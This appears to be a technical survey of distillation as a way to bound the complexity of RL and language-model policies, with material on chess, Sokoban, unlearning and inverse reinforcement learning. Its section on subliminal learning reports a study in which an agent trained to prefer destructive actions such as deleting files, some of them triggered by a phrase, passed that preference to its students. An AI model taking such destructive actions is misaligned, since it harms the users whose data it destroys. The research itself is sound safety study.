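|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three returns are the highest possible. The cart-pole tree makes a single comparison and then pushes left or right. The half-cheetah tree needs thousands of nodes where a linear policy needs 108 weights, because each leaf gives fixed joint forces and the tree can only approximate a smooth response in steps. To stay within 0.01 of the line $y = x$ between 0 and 1, a tree needs 50 leaves, while a linear formula needs two numbers. But a small tree can represent a policy made of sharp thresholds on single inputs, which a linear formula cannot represent.

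The Pong tree has 384 comparisons and 385 leaves. With 32 bits per threshold, it takes about 14,700 bits, less than a hundredth of the 2.0 million bits for the smallest Pong student of Rusu and colleagues. But the tree takes as input seven numbers that describe the ball and the paddle, while the student works from pixels. A fair comparison would add the length of a program that finds the ball and the paddle on the screen. Pong's graphics are so plain that the total would probably still be much smaller than the student, but this would be harder to argue for a game with busier graphics.

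Plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to reach the perfect score in Pong, ten times as many as VIPER. For a score of 20, it needed 3,459 nodes, while VIPER needed 127. Bastani and colleagues attribute the difference to VIPER's focus on critical states. VIPER can save nodes by ignoring the teacher's choices where they matter little, so its small trees may copy the teacher less closely than DAgger's large ones. The paper reports only the trees' returns, not how often they agree with the teacher. In an example the paper constructs, one policy differs from the teacher on a single step per episode and earns nothing, while another differs on almost every step and earns nearly the full return.

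A student with a perfect average return can still fail in rare cases. The 31-node tree for simplified Pong earned the highest possible return, but a verification program found a starting position from which it could miss the ball. Adding one comparison at the top of the tree fixed the problem. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that even VIPER's trees are not the smallest possible, so 769 nodes is an upper bound for trees as well.

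### Small programs in a common language

Comparing different kinds of student fairly requires a common unit. Kohler and colleagues distilled existing agents into roughly 40,000 students, which included linear policies, decision trees, small networks and oblique trees, which compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold. They translated some of these students into plain Python, with every operation written out in sequence, and measured each program's size in bytes. For Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, a linear policy becomes a program that computes three formulas, with nine constants in total, and takes the action with the highest result.

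No kind of student was best on every task. Networks tended to get the highest returns on classic control tasks such as cart-pole, and trees tended to get the highest on Atari games with object positions as inputs. Someone who measured policy complexity only with trees would therefore rank some tasks differently from someone who used only networks. Students almost always matched their teachers' returns on the classic tasks, but on simulated robots and Atari the average student fell well short, even with the best training method.

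Writing out every operation makes the programs comparable, but it unrolls loops, so a loop that repeats one line a thousand times becomes a thousand lines. This makes the size in bytes closer to the size of a circuit than to a description length, and it can greatly overstate the complexity of a policy that reuses the same few instructions.

Kohler and colleagues also measured how long each program takes to choose an action, since a program's size does not determine its speed. A balanced tree of 769 nodes makes only eight or nine comparisons per decision, whereas a network or a linear policy uses all its weights every time.

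### Chess with and without search

A search program is the opposite of a tree, because it uses a small set of instructions a very large number of times. One example is Stockfish, the chess engine whose evaluations Ruoss and colleagues trained searchless networks to predict. In an early version of their paper, *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), they also counted how often the networks chose Stockfish's move. The test used about 62,000 positions from ordinary games, roughly 15% of which were also in the training data. The tournament ratings differ slightly from those in the later version:

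| Student | Same move as Stockfish | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million weights | 64.2% | 2007 |
| 136 million weights | 68.5% | 2224 |
| 270 million weights | 69.4% | 2299 |

Stockfish itself had a rating of 2706. Using thirty times as many weights raised agreement by about five percentage points, and at that rate no practical network of this type would come near full agreement.

The reason is that a program can reuse the same formula in a loop, while these networks are feedforward, so information passes only once through a fixed series of layers. Suppose a program searches four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, with 30 legal moves each time. It reaches 30⁴ = 810,000 final positions and evaluates them one after another with the same small formula. If that formula has 1,000 weights, the program stores only those weights and a loop. A feedforward network that did the same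 work in the most direct way, with a separate copy of the formula for each position, would need 810 million weights.

A trained network can learn patterns that predict the result of the search without copying it step by step, and the 9-million-weight student shows how much a network can learn this way. But Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* that a simple network will struggle to predict the value of every chess position, whereas a planner can work out each value when it needs it. Some evaluations depend on one forced line of play that resembles no common pattern, and there are far too many such lines to memorise.

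Search may not account for all of the missing 30%. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long per move, a student with 9 million weights agreed with it about as often, 63.0% of the time compared with 62.2% before. If depth of search were the main obstacle, the stronger teacher should have been harder to copy. Near-ties between moves probably account for many of the disagreements. Stockfish's choice under a time limit also depends slightly on the speed of the machine, which no student can predict from the position.

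The design of the network matters as well. In the same set of experiments, a transformer agreed with Stockfish on 63.0% of positions and a convolutional network, a design common in image processing, on 37.6%, though Ruoss and colleagues warn that they did not tune the convolutional network much. *Chessformer* (2026) compares stronger models. It reports that Leela Chess Zero, a leading engine that combines a network with search, gained more than 100 rating points when a transformer of 191 million weights replaced a convolutional network of 195 million. The training may have differed too, but the number of weights cannot explain the gain. A student class therefore needs a narrower definition than "neural network".

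Adding search to a network changes its play far more than adding weights. In the tournament of Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero's policy network had a rating of 1620 alone. AlphaZero with 400 simulated continuations per move had a rating of 2502, higher than the largest student's, although its networks have only about a tenth as many weights. Newer results show the same pattern, on rating scales that are not comparable with one another:

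- *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a rating of 1,658 for its network without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. A much smaller distilled student reached 2,873 with the same amount of search, so it outplayed its teacher's bare network by a wide margin.
- *CHSM8* (2026) tested a model called ChessLFM, which gained about 310 points from its own search and took 30 times as long per move.

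Search does not always win, however. *CHSM8* also found that several recent networks without search were stronger than ChessLFM with it.

### Recurrent agents that use their weights repeatedly

Recurrent networks, such as the 2,084-weight drone controller, also contain a loop of their own and apply the same weights at every step, so they can do more computation without more weights. The clearest evidence for this comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve.

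Guez and colleagues built agents from convolutional layers with memory, and their standard agent runs three such layers three times before every move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained this recurrent design again in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, along with a feedforward network. The recurrent agent solved 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels with 1,285,125 weights, while the feedforward network solved 59.4% with 3,068,421.

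The researchers then gave the trained agent extra thinking steps at the start of a level. During these steps, the agent received the same picture repeatedly and updated its memory, but its chosen moves had no effect. Six steps raised the success rate by 4.7% without changing any weights. The success rate fell slightly with more than 16 steps, but the agent could solve one large level from another collection only after 128. Guez and colleagues had found an improvement of about 5% in their own agents, but none in a recurrent network without convolutional layers.

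Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Some parts of the agent's memory hold a planned route for each box. At each pass, the same small sets of weights extend the routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and shorten any route that runs into an obstacle. A longer route needs more passes but no more weights. (Whether such a process gives the agent a goal is a separate question.)

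A direct feedforward copy of the agent would need many more weights. Each of the agent's recurrent layers has 148,800 weights, judging by the difference in size between the agent and a one-layer version. With six thinking steps, the agent applies its layers 63 times before the first move. A feedforward network with separate weights for each application would need about 9.4 million, compared with 446,400 in the agent's recurrent layers. For the level that required 128 thinking steps, it would need about 173 million. A more efficient feedforward network might need fewer, so these estimates are not lower bounds.

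Guez and colleagues tested a milder version of this trade by comparing three layers run three times with nine separate layers run once, which involve the same number of layer applications. On ordinary levels, both eventually reached similar scores. On harder ones, the nine-layer agent solved 94% and the three-layer agent 91.5%, so the extra weights helped. On the hardest levels, the nine-layer agent solved 80% in under 48 minutes, while a conventional search program guided by a one-layer agent solved 94% but took ten hours.

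A student without memory cannot copy some of the agent's behavior, however many weights it has. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent often walks in a circle before it pushes a box, and that its internal plan changes faster during these circles than at other times. When the agent returns to its starting square, the board looks the same as before, but the agent's memory has changed, so it can choose a different move. A student that sees only the current board and always takes its top action must choose the same move both times. If it copies the agent's first choice in every state of the circle, it will repeat the circle forever. A modest recurrent student could avoid this.

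Even the recurrent agent's weight count depends on the form chosen for the network. Its final layers connect 10 × 10 × 32 memory values to 256 units, which takes 819,200 of the 1,285,125 weights. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final layers with a few simple linear readouts, combined by seven learned numbers. The replacement chose the same action as the original in 83% of the states they fitted it on, so a far smaller formula can approximate fairly well what most of the weights compute.

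### The shortest description across kinds

A statement such as "this policy needs at most 60,000 weights" is incomplete without the kind of student, including whether it has memory, how many steps it may run and what processes its inputs. To turn results for several kinds into one bound, a researcher can convert each to bits and take the smallest total. If there are $k$ kinds, then up to a fixed constant

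$$K(a_{1:n}\mid s_{1:n}) \;\le\; \min_{C}\,\bigl(B_C + E_C + c_C\bigr) + \log_2 k.$$

For each kind $C$, $B_C$ is the length of the best student found, $E_C$ is the length of its list of corrections, and $c_C$ is the length of the interpreter that runs it. The last term specifies the winning kind and takes two bits when there are four kinds. If there is only one kind of student, the interpreter is the same for every teacher and its length can be left out. Comparisons between kinds must include this length, because one kind's interpreter may contain a dictionary of images or a search algorithm.

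The chess results show how much the total can differ from a ranking by agreement. The largest training set has about 528 million positions, with 29 legal moves each on average. If the students agree with Stockfish as often there as on the test positions, and each weight takes 32 bits, the lengths in millions of bits are about:

| Description of Stockfish's moves | Student | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
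| Plain list | 0 | 2,570 | 2,570 |
| 9 million weights | 290 | 1,410 | 1,700 |
| 136 million weights | 4,350 | 1,280 | 5,630 |
| 270 million weights | 8,640 | 1,250 | 9,890 |

The smallest network gives the shortest total, even though it agrees with Stockfish least often. The other two networks give totals longer than the plain list. The largest network's total would be shorter than the smallest's only for more than about 28 billion positions. If rounding the weights to four bits left the moves unchanged, the largest network's total would be slightly shorter than the list, but the smallest network's total would still be the shortest.

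Stockfish itself is a better description than any of these students. The program takes up some tens of megabytes, or a few hundred million bits, and needs almost no corrections if it runs on a similar machine with the same time limits. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) notes that recent versions of Stockfish use neural networks to evaluate positions. The weights of these networks count towards the program's length and make up much of it.

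This bound does not account for running time. Ruoss and colleagues measured an average of 1.5 seconds per position for Stockfish, compared with 0.06 seconds for their largest student and 0.015 for their smallest. To find the smallest network that could represent Stockfish's policy at a network's speed, one has to exclude Stockfish from the minimum and compare only students with a similar limit on computation per move.

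## Tests on states outside the distillation data

Whatever kind of student a researcher trains, comparing it with its teacher is possible only in a sample of states. Suppose the two networks choose the same action in all $n$ test states, which the researcher drew independently from some distribution and did not use in training. If their true disagreement rate on that distribution were $p$, the chance of such a perfect result would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

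$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the student matches its teacher on all 10,000 states, the researcher can be 95% confident that it disagrees less than about 0.03% of the time. That bound may still be too loose, because the theorem on return quoted earlier requires a disagreement rate below one in 20,000 to keep the student's return within 1 of the teacher's, on a scale from −100 to 100. Establishing that rate takes about 60,000 states with no disagreements.

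The calculation assumes independent states, but consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from ten episodes may contain little more information than ten frames. Drawing one state from each of 10,000 episodes avoids this problem. The calculation also assumes that only one student is tested. A researcher looking for the smallest match might test 20 students on the same states, and a poor one could pass by luck. To keep 95% confidence in whichever student passes, the limit has to rise from $\ln(20)/n$ to $\ln(20\times 20)/n$, or about 0.06% for 10,000 states.

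Perfect agreement on the test states is evidence only about the distribution they came from. In the corridor, a teacher that heads for the coin and a student that always goes right agree in every test with the coin in the tenth cell, but they disagree in every state when the coin is in the first cell. If a new distribution makes no state more than $C$ times as likely as the old one did, the disagreement rate can rise at most $C$-fold, so with $C = 100$ an upper limit of 0.03% becomes 3%. This bound doesn't apply if the new distribution includes states that the old one never produces, because no finite $C$ satisfies the condition.

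### Whose states the student sees

A student's own mistakes are the most common source of off-distribution states. A student trained only on the teacher's play has to act in states that its own play produces, and its errors accumulate over the episode, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *REGEN*. Suppose a student picks the wrong action in 1% of the states in its teacher's play, and after its first mistake gets every later action wrong. In 100-step episodes, it makes a mistake in 63% of episodes and takes an average of 37 wrong actions per episode. A student that errs in 1% of all states, including those its mistakes lead to, averages only one. In short episodes, the first student's wrong actions grow roughly with the square of the episode's length.

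DAgger, which the VIPER trees build on, reduces this problem by training the student on states from both the teacher's play and the student's. This requires the teacher's output on new states, which Spigler notes is always available in policy distillation.

The choice of states affects the measurement as well as the training. The corridor student that wrongly goes left in the fifth cell agrees with its teacher in eight of the nine states, but once it is stuck between the fourth and fifth cells, it agrees in only half of the states it visits. Students of different sizes also visit different states, so comparing them fairly requires a common test set.

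Researchers who distil language models now often use the student's own states too. Here the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, contrast two losses for a complete answer $y$:

$$L_{\text{teacher's text}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_S(y)}\right], \qquad L_{\text{student's text}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_S(y)}{\pi_T(y)}\right],$$

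where $\pi_T(y)$ and $\pi_S(y)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to the answer. These are the usual KL divergence and the reverse divergence from the Atari experiments, applied to whole answers. Training with the right-hand loss is known as on-policy distillation, because it uses the student's own answers.

Generating new text throughout training takes a lot of computation, so some methods collect the student's text once, before distillation starts. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (Ai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of both types, using a teacher with 8 billion weights. A student with 1.7 billion weights scored 19.8% on a mathematics competition when trained on text collected once, and 17.5% after standard on-policy distillation with fresh text. On a coding test, it scored 5.8% with text collected once and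 7.5% with fresh text. States from an earlier version of the student therefore seem nearly as useful as current ones, at least for accuracy.

These states may be unfamiliar to the teacher too. Ai and colleagues treat its failures as a fault in the training signal, because they want a student that solves problems. But when the goal is to measure the teacher's complexity, the student has to copy even bad actions, because they are part of the policy. If the teacher behaves erratically in states it never trained on, a student may need many more weights to match it there than in ordinary play.

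On-policy distillation can also move away from copying altogether. Yang and colleagues add a reference model and a factor $\lambda$, and the ideal student then gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_T(y)^{\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the ideal student's policy is the same as the teacher's. Above 1, it exaggerates the teacher's differences from the reference. For example, if the teacher gives one of two possible answers 80% and the reference gives it 50%, the ideal student at $\lambda = 1.5$ gives it 89%. Yang and colleagues used a setting above 1 to merge several specialist teachers into one student. The student outperformed each teacher in that teacher's own field, so it was not an exact copy of any of them.

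### Small students on unseen levels

Spigler measured what the choice of states is worth for small students. He compared distillation on the teacher's states, distillation on the student's states, and his own method, proximal policy distillation, which uses the student's states and adds the game's rewards. The tests covered Atari games, simulated robots in MuJoCo, and Procgen, a set of games in which a program generates the levels. The Procgen teachers and students trained on 200 levels and then played others. These are the students' returns as percentages of the teachers' on the same levels:

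| Test | Student's size relative to teacher | Teacher's states | Student's states | Student's states and rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | about a quarter | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Atari | about a quarter | 86 | 94 | 97 |
| Procgen, unseen levels | about a quarter | 72 | 78 | 93 |
| Procgen, unseen levels | same | 84 | 88 | 103 |
| Procgen, training levels | about a quarter | 62 | 71 | 81 |
| Procgen, training levels | same | 76 | 79 | 88 |

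On unseen Procgen levels, the small students lost 28% of the teacher's return when they trained on states the teacher visited and 22% when they trained on states they visited themselves. Students of the teacher's size, which are certainly large enough to represent its policy, lost 16% and 12%, more than half as much as the small students.

The rest of the loss may not come from size either. The small Procgen students used an older design of image-processing layers, and distillation lasted 2 million steps, compared with 30 million for the teachers' training. In Miner, one of the four Procgen games, small students kept 19% to 27% of the teacher's return on the training levels. Even students of the teacher's size kept just 35% to 66%, so most of the loss there probably comes from training.

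The students fell further behind their teachers on the training levels than on the unseen ones, so the change of levels does not explain the losses. The teachers' return dropped from about 7.1 on the training levels to 5.1 on the unseen ones, which made them easier to match. The unseen levels also come from the same generator as the training levels, so in CoinRun an agent that follows the wrong goal can still do well on them.

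The 99% for MuJoCo is an average that leaves out extreme results. On Humanoid, the most complicated robot, the small student trained on the teacher's states kept 83% of the teacher's return. A student more than three times the teacher's size kept 82%, so the loss was not caused by having too few weights.

All these figures are returns, and the method with the highest returns is the one that is least clearly copying the teacher. Spigler added noise to the weights of some Atari teachers, which cut their scores to 34% of the original, and then distilled these damaged teachers into larger students. Students trained on the teacher's states or their own reached 40% and 46% respectively, while those that also trained on rewards reached 64%. These last students had corrected many of the damaged teacher's mistakes instead of copying them.

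### Agreement for different reasons

A student can also agree with its teacher while relying on different features of the input. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this with datasets in which several cues predict the right answer. In one dataset, each example joins a small photograph to a picture of clothing, whose type depends on the photograph's class. A patch of random pixels covers part of the photograph, in a position that also depends on the class. A network can therefore get the answer from the photograph, the clothing or the position of the patch.

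Wu and colleagues could switch each cue on or off, which gave seven datasets with at least one cue. They trained a teacher on each dataset, distilled it into students using each of the seven datasets, and tested every student on all seven. Teacher and student had the same architecture, so a student always had enough weights to match its teacher.

The counterfactual tests altered or removed one cue, such as clothing, and left the others unchanged. The network relies on clothing if and only if its answer changes when the clothing does. By the paper's definition, distillation transfers the teacher's knowledge only if the student responds to such changes the way the teacher does.

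Under ordinary distillation, students favoured the simplest cue, the patch. When it was present in both the teacher's data and the distillation data, they learned to use it almost perfectly and largely ignored the photograph and the clothing. The teachers had the same preference, so in this case the students copied them fairly faithfully.

But a student could also learn a cue that was absent from its teacher's training. Suppose the teacher trained with the patch alone, and the distillation examples contain both the patch and the clothing. The teacher labels these examples correctly from the patch, but the clothing predicts its labels equally well. The student can learn to use the clothing instead, and the two networks will agree until someone removes or moves the patch.

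Conversely, a student can miss the rule its teacher uses. Wu and colleagues gave networks strings of bits containing an easy task and a hard one. Both tasks were to say whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even, but for the hard task the network also had to work out which positions counted. The teacher had learned the hard task. The student never learned it when the two tasks had the same answer in every distillation example. If the answers differed in even some of the examples, the student did learn the hard task, though it took longer when such examples were rare.

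A small network that can compute an easy rule but not a harder one will still match the teacher perfectly on examples where the two rules agree. If the distillation data contains only such examples, the size of the smallest student gives an upper bound on the complexity of the easy rule, and this bound may be far below what the teacher's policy needs on other states. Adding examples on which the rules disagree would reveal the small student's errors, but this requires some idea of what the alternative rules are.

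Wu and colleagues tried two other losses in the hope of transferring more of the teacher's rule. Jacobian matching compares how the two networks' outputs change when the input changes slightly. If $J_T(x)$ and $J_S(x)$ are the tables of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input, the extra loss is

$$\lVert J_S(x) - J_T(x)\rVert^2.$$

In the clothing example, the teacher's output does not change when a pixel of the clothing changes, so the loss penalizes a student that relies on the clothing, even though its answers are right. Students trained with this loss picked up fewer cues that appeared only in the distillation data, and they learned the hard bit task faster. But on the images, the effect was small and did not appear in every case.

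The contrastive loss trains the student so that its activations in the layer before the output can pick out the teacher's activations for the same input from those for other inputs. This gave the closest match between the two networks' output probabilities and reduced the use of the patch when only one of the two datasets contained it. It also lowered accuracy by around 40%, perhaps because it trains slowly and every student had the same number of epochs. Wu and colleagues caution that the effects of all these losses vary with the dataset.

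### Abilities that stay behind

Some of what a network has learned may not appear in its outputs. The usual methods for removing a dangerous ability from a language model, known as unlearning, train the model to stop displaying the ability, but a little further training on the right material often brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a student distilled from such a model inherits the hidden ability.

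"Distillation Robustifies Unlearning" describes an experiment on a model of 100 million weights trained on equal amounts of English and Korean text. Three unlearning methods were used separately to suppress the model's Korean, and each suppressed model was distilled into a student of the same architecture with random initial weights. The suppressed models and the students were then trained on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates, and the best result for each was kept. The suppressed models quickly recovered their Korean, but the students learned it much more slowly, some nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. Experiments on removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction gave similar results.

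Another experiment shows that the difference lies in the weights. Lee and colleagues took a model that had not been trained on Korean and trained two students to match its outputs in both Korean and the language it was trained on. One student started from random weights and the other from the weights of a model trained on both languages. Both students matched the teacher almost perfectly, but the one that started from the bilingual model relearned Korean far faster.

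The two students had nearly the same policy on the tested text, so a measure of policy complexity should give them nearly the same value. How quickly a network learns something new is a property of its weights, and distillation can fail to preserve it without reducing the student's agreement with the teacher. The smallest student may therefore be much simpler than the teacher network, and a low bound on the policy's complexity does not rule out hidden abilities in the teacher.

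In a version of the method that takes less compute, Lee and colleagues shrank the suppressed model's weights by a fraction $\alpha$, added a little noise and then trained the damaged network to match the suppressed model's outputs. Korean became harder to recover even at $\alpha = 0.2$, but multiplication and division became meaningfully harder to recover only from about $\alpha = 0.55$. A student that keeps much of its teacher's weights, as a pruned copy does, may therefore keep hidden abilities that a student with random starting weights would lose.

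### Traits that carry over

Other experiments found the reverse, with students acquiring traits that seem to be missing from the distillation data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues made a language model favour a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any that referred to the animal. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the remaining sequences, and it came to favour the same animal, an effect they called subliminal learning. Li, Ying and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) with a model of 7 billion weights. It named the cat as its favourite animal 3.1% of the time before training and 91.1% afterwards, while a control student trained on an unbiased model's numbers named it 2.9% of the time.

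*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a teacher can also pass abilities to a student model through unrelated data. Training on such data from a suitable teacher raised a model's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%.

The usual explanation depends on shared starting weights. Suppose teacher and student both start at $\theta_0$, and the teacher's training has since moved its weights by $\Delta$. For some input, let $J$ be the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, with step size $\eta$, then changes the student's weights by

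$$\delta = \eta J^{\top}\!J\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step never points away from the direction the teacher moved, whether the input is a photograph, a list of numbers or random noise. As its weights move in that direction, the student also picks up some of what the teacher learned about other inputs.

Li and colleagues repeated a small experiment that shows this effect. The teacher and student networks each had ten outputs for recognising digits and some extra outputs with no task. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student then learned to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. When the student had the same starting weights as the teacher, it recognised 75.2% of real digits, although it had trained on neither digits nor labels. This fell to 9.5%, about the same as guessing,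 when the starting weights were different.

A smaller student cannot have the same starting weights as the teacher, because it has fewer of them. The direction $\Delta$ is a list of changes to the teacher's weights, and it has no counterpart in a network of another shape. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains that the starting weights must match because the student can recover the teacher's preference from the numbers only if it shares the internal structure that turned the preference into those numbers. A small student that starts from random weights normally learns about the teacher only from its outputs on the distillation states, so the student's behaviour elsewhere depends on its own architecture and training.

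Later work has weakened the claim that shared weights are necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small language models on number sequences. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
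|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million weights) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between models of different sizes happened more often than chance would explain, but the typical gain was about a twentieth of that between identical models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer from a teacher in one model family to students in another. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the network, and that it disappears when all the weights are trained. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer in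 an experiment that trained all the weights.

The transfer between unlike models may come from something visible in the outputs, such as how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that kept only these frequencies. In one model family, the random sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the effect between identical models. A biased teacher evidently uses some numbers more than others, and a student of any size could learn that.

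When students trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, identical teacher-student pairs had no consistent advantage over different ones. Those probabilities cover animal names even where the text mentions no animals. When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's most likely tokens and removed the animal names, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-weight model to the larger one. A small student can therefore pick up a trait from the teacher's full probabilities that it would miss if it trained only on the chosen actions.

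The best evidence for agents comes from *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026). Dang, Xie and Younis trained a language-model agent to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting a file when archiving it would be enough. They then had it write plans for harmless tasks and discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything similar. They trained students on the remaining plans and tested them on 100 ambiguous tasks. A student with 8 billion weights, the same size as the teacher, chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. A student with 3 billion weights did so in 16.6%, compared with 3.6%.

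The smaller student's result is hard to interpret. Its rate was 28.0%, 21.8% and 0.0% in three training runs, and its overall gain of 13 points could be a side effect of distillation. Distillation from a harmless teacher raised the larger model's rate by 15 points, because the student learned to act at once without investigating. This side effect nearly vanished in the larger model in a second test, where agents could look into a problem before acting. In that test, the smaller student still chose a destructive action first 31.3% of the time, compared with 12.4% for its original model, but Dang and colleagues report no harmless-teacher control for that size. Both students also began as trained language models from the same family, so they had far more in common with the teacher than a small network with random weights would.

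Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to be destructive mainly when a particular phrase appeared in the task. Its students did not inherit this behaviour, though the teacher had learned it only weakly. A randomly initialised student would be even less likely to acquire such a behaviour if the phrase never appeared in its distillation states and the teacher's outputs there contained no trace of it. The student could match the teacher in all those states, and its size would then be an upper bound on the complexity of a policy without the trigger.

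## From the size of a policy to its objective

An agent's objective is not necessarily simple just because a small student network can copy the agent's actions. An objective is a hypothesis about what those actions aim at, and inferring the objective from the actions requires assumptions about the environment and about how the agent turns an objective into actions.

### Rewards that fit a policy

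Researchers usually write an objective as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. A reward function fits a policy if no other policy earns a higher return under it. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) characterised all the reward functions that fit a given policy.

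There is always at least one. If the policy $\pi$ takes one definite action in each state, it is optimal for a reward that pays for taking that action:

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A program that computes the policy needs only one extra comparison to compute this reward. Let $K(\pi)$ be the policy's Kolmogorov complexity and $B(\hat w)$, as before, the length of a matching student. Then, with $c$ and $c'$ as constants,

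$$K(R_\pi) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c \;\le\; B(\hat w) + c'.$$

So a small student proves that some simple reward fits the policy, but the result is trivial. For the corridor agent that always goes right, the reward is 1 for each move to the right, which doesn't settle whether the agent is seeking the coin or the end of the corridor. An even simpler reward is 0 for everything, which gives all policies the same return and so makes them all optimal, including ones far too complex for any student to reproduce.

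A simple policy can also fit a very complex reward. Suppose each of the nine cells without the coin gives a reward of less than 0.0001 per step, written out to a thousand random digits. Going right is still the best policy, because one wasted step lowers the return by at least 0.009, and the small rewards on a ten-step trip add up to less than 0.001. This reward takes about 30,000 bits to write down, while the policy takes one.

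One can also go in the other direction and compute the policy from the reward $R$. This requires a description of the environment $E$ and a planner $p$, which is the procedure that turns a reward into actions:

$$K(\pi) \;\le\; K(R) + K(E) + K(p) + c.$$

If the policy is complex, then the reward, the environment or the planner must be complex too. In a large random maze, for instance, the reward may be 1 for reaching the exit, and the policy is complex only because the maze is.

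This inequality gives a lower limit on the reward's complexity only if we have a lower limit on the policy's, and a student provides only an upper limit. Suppose the smallest student found takes 100,000 bits, the environment 20,000 and the planner 5,000. If the policy needed all 100,000 bits, the reward would need at least about 75,000. But if an undiscovered program of 1,000 bits computed the same policy, the inequality would put no useful lower limit on the reward's complexity.

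Ng and Russell thought that rewards tend to be simpler than policies. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes them as calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In chess, for example, the reward can be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but a network needs millions of weights to play well without searching. If most tasks are like chess, a student's size mainly reflects how hard it is to turn the reward into actions, and greatly overstates the complexity of the objective.

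### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

The inequalities assume that the planner is known, but an observer sees only the agent's actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the case where both the planner and the reward are unknown. They were interested in inferring what people want, but their formal results apply to any policy. They define a planner as any function from rewards to policies, however irrational, and call a planner and reward compatible with a policy if the planner maps that reward to that policy.

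All of these pairs are compatible with an agent that always goes right along the corridor:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest return | 1 for reaching the coin |
| Takes the action with the highest return | 1 for reaching the right-hand end |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move right |
| Takes the action with the lowest return | −1 for reaching the coin |
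| Goes right whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |

Every reward is compatible with every policy, because some planner ignores the reward and outputs that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring simple pairs does not rule out the strange ones. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a short program can turn the policy into the third or fifth type of pair in the table, so these pairs are only slightly more complex than the policy and within a small constant of the simplest compatible pair. Reversing both the planner and the reward, as in the fourth row, also adds only a few bits, so an agent that wants the coin and one that hates it but plans perversely are about equally simple.

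The constant depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language it could be large. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that for humans, the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every human bias and its strength. This part of their argument is weaker for a trained agent. A chess program may simply search for a win, in which case the sensible pair is about as short as any other. But a pair that gives a reward of 1 for whichever move the search picks is only a few bits longer, so simplicity would hardly favour the sensible pair.

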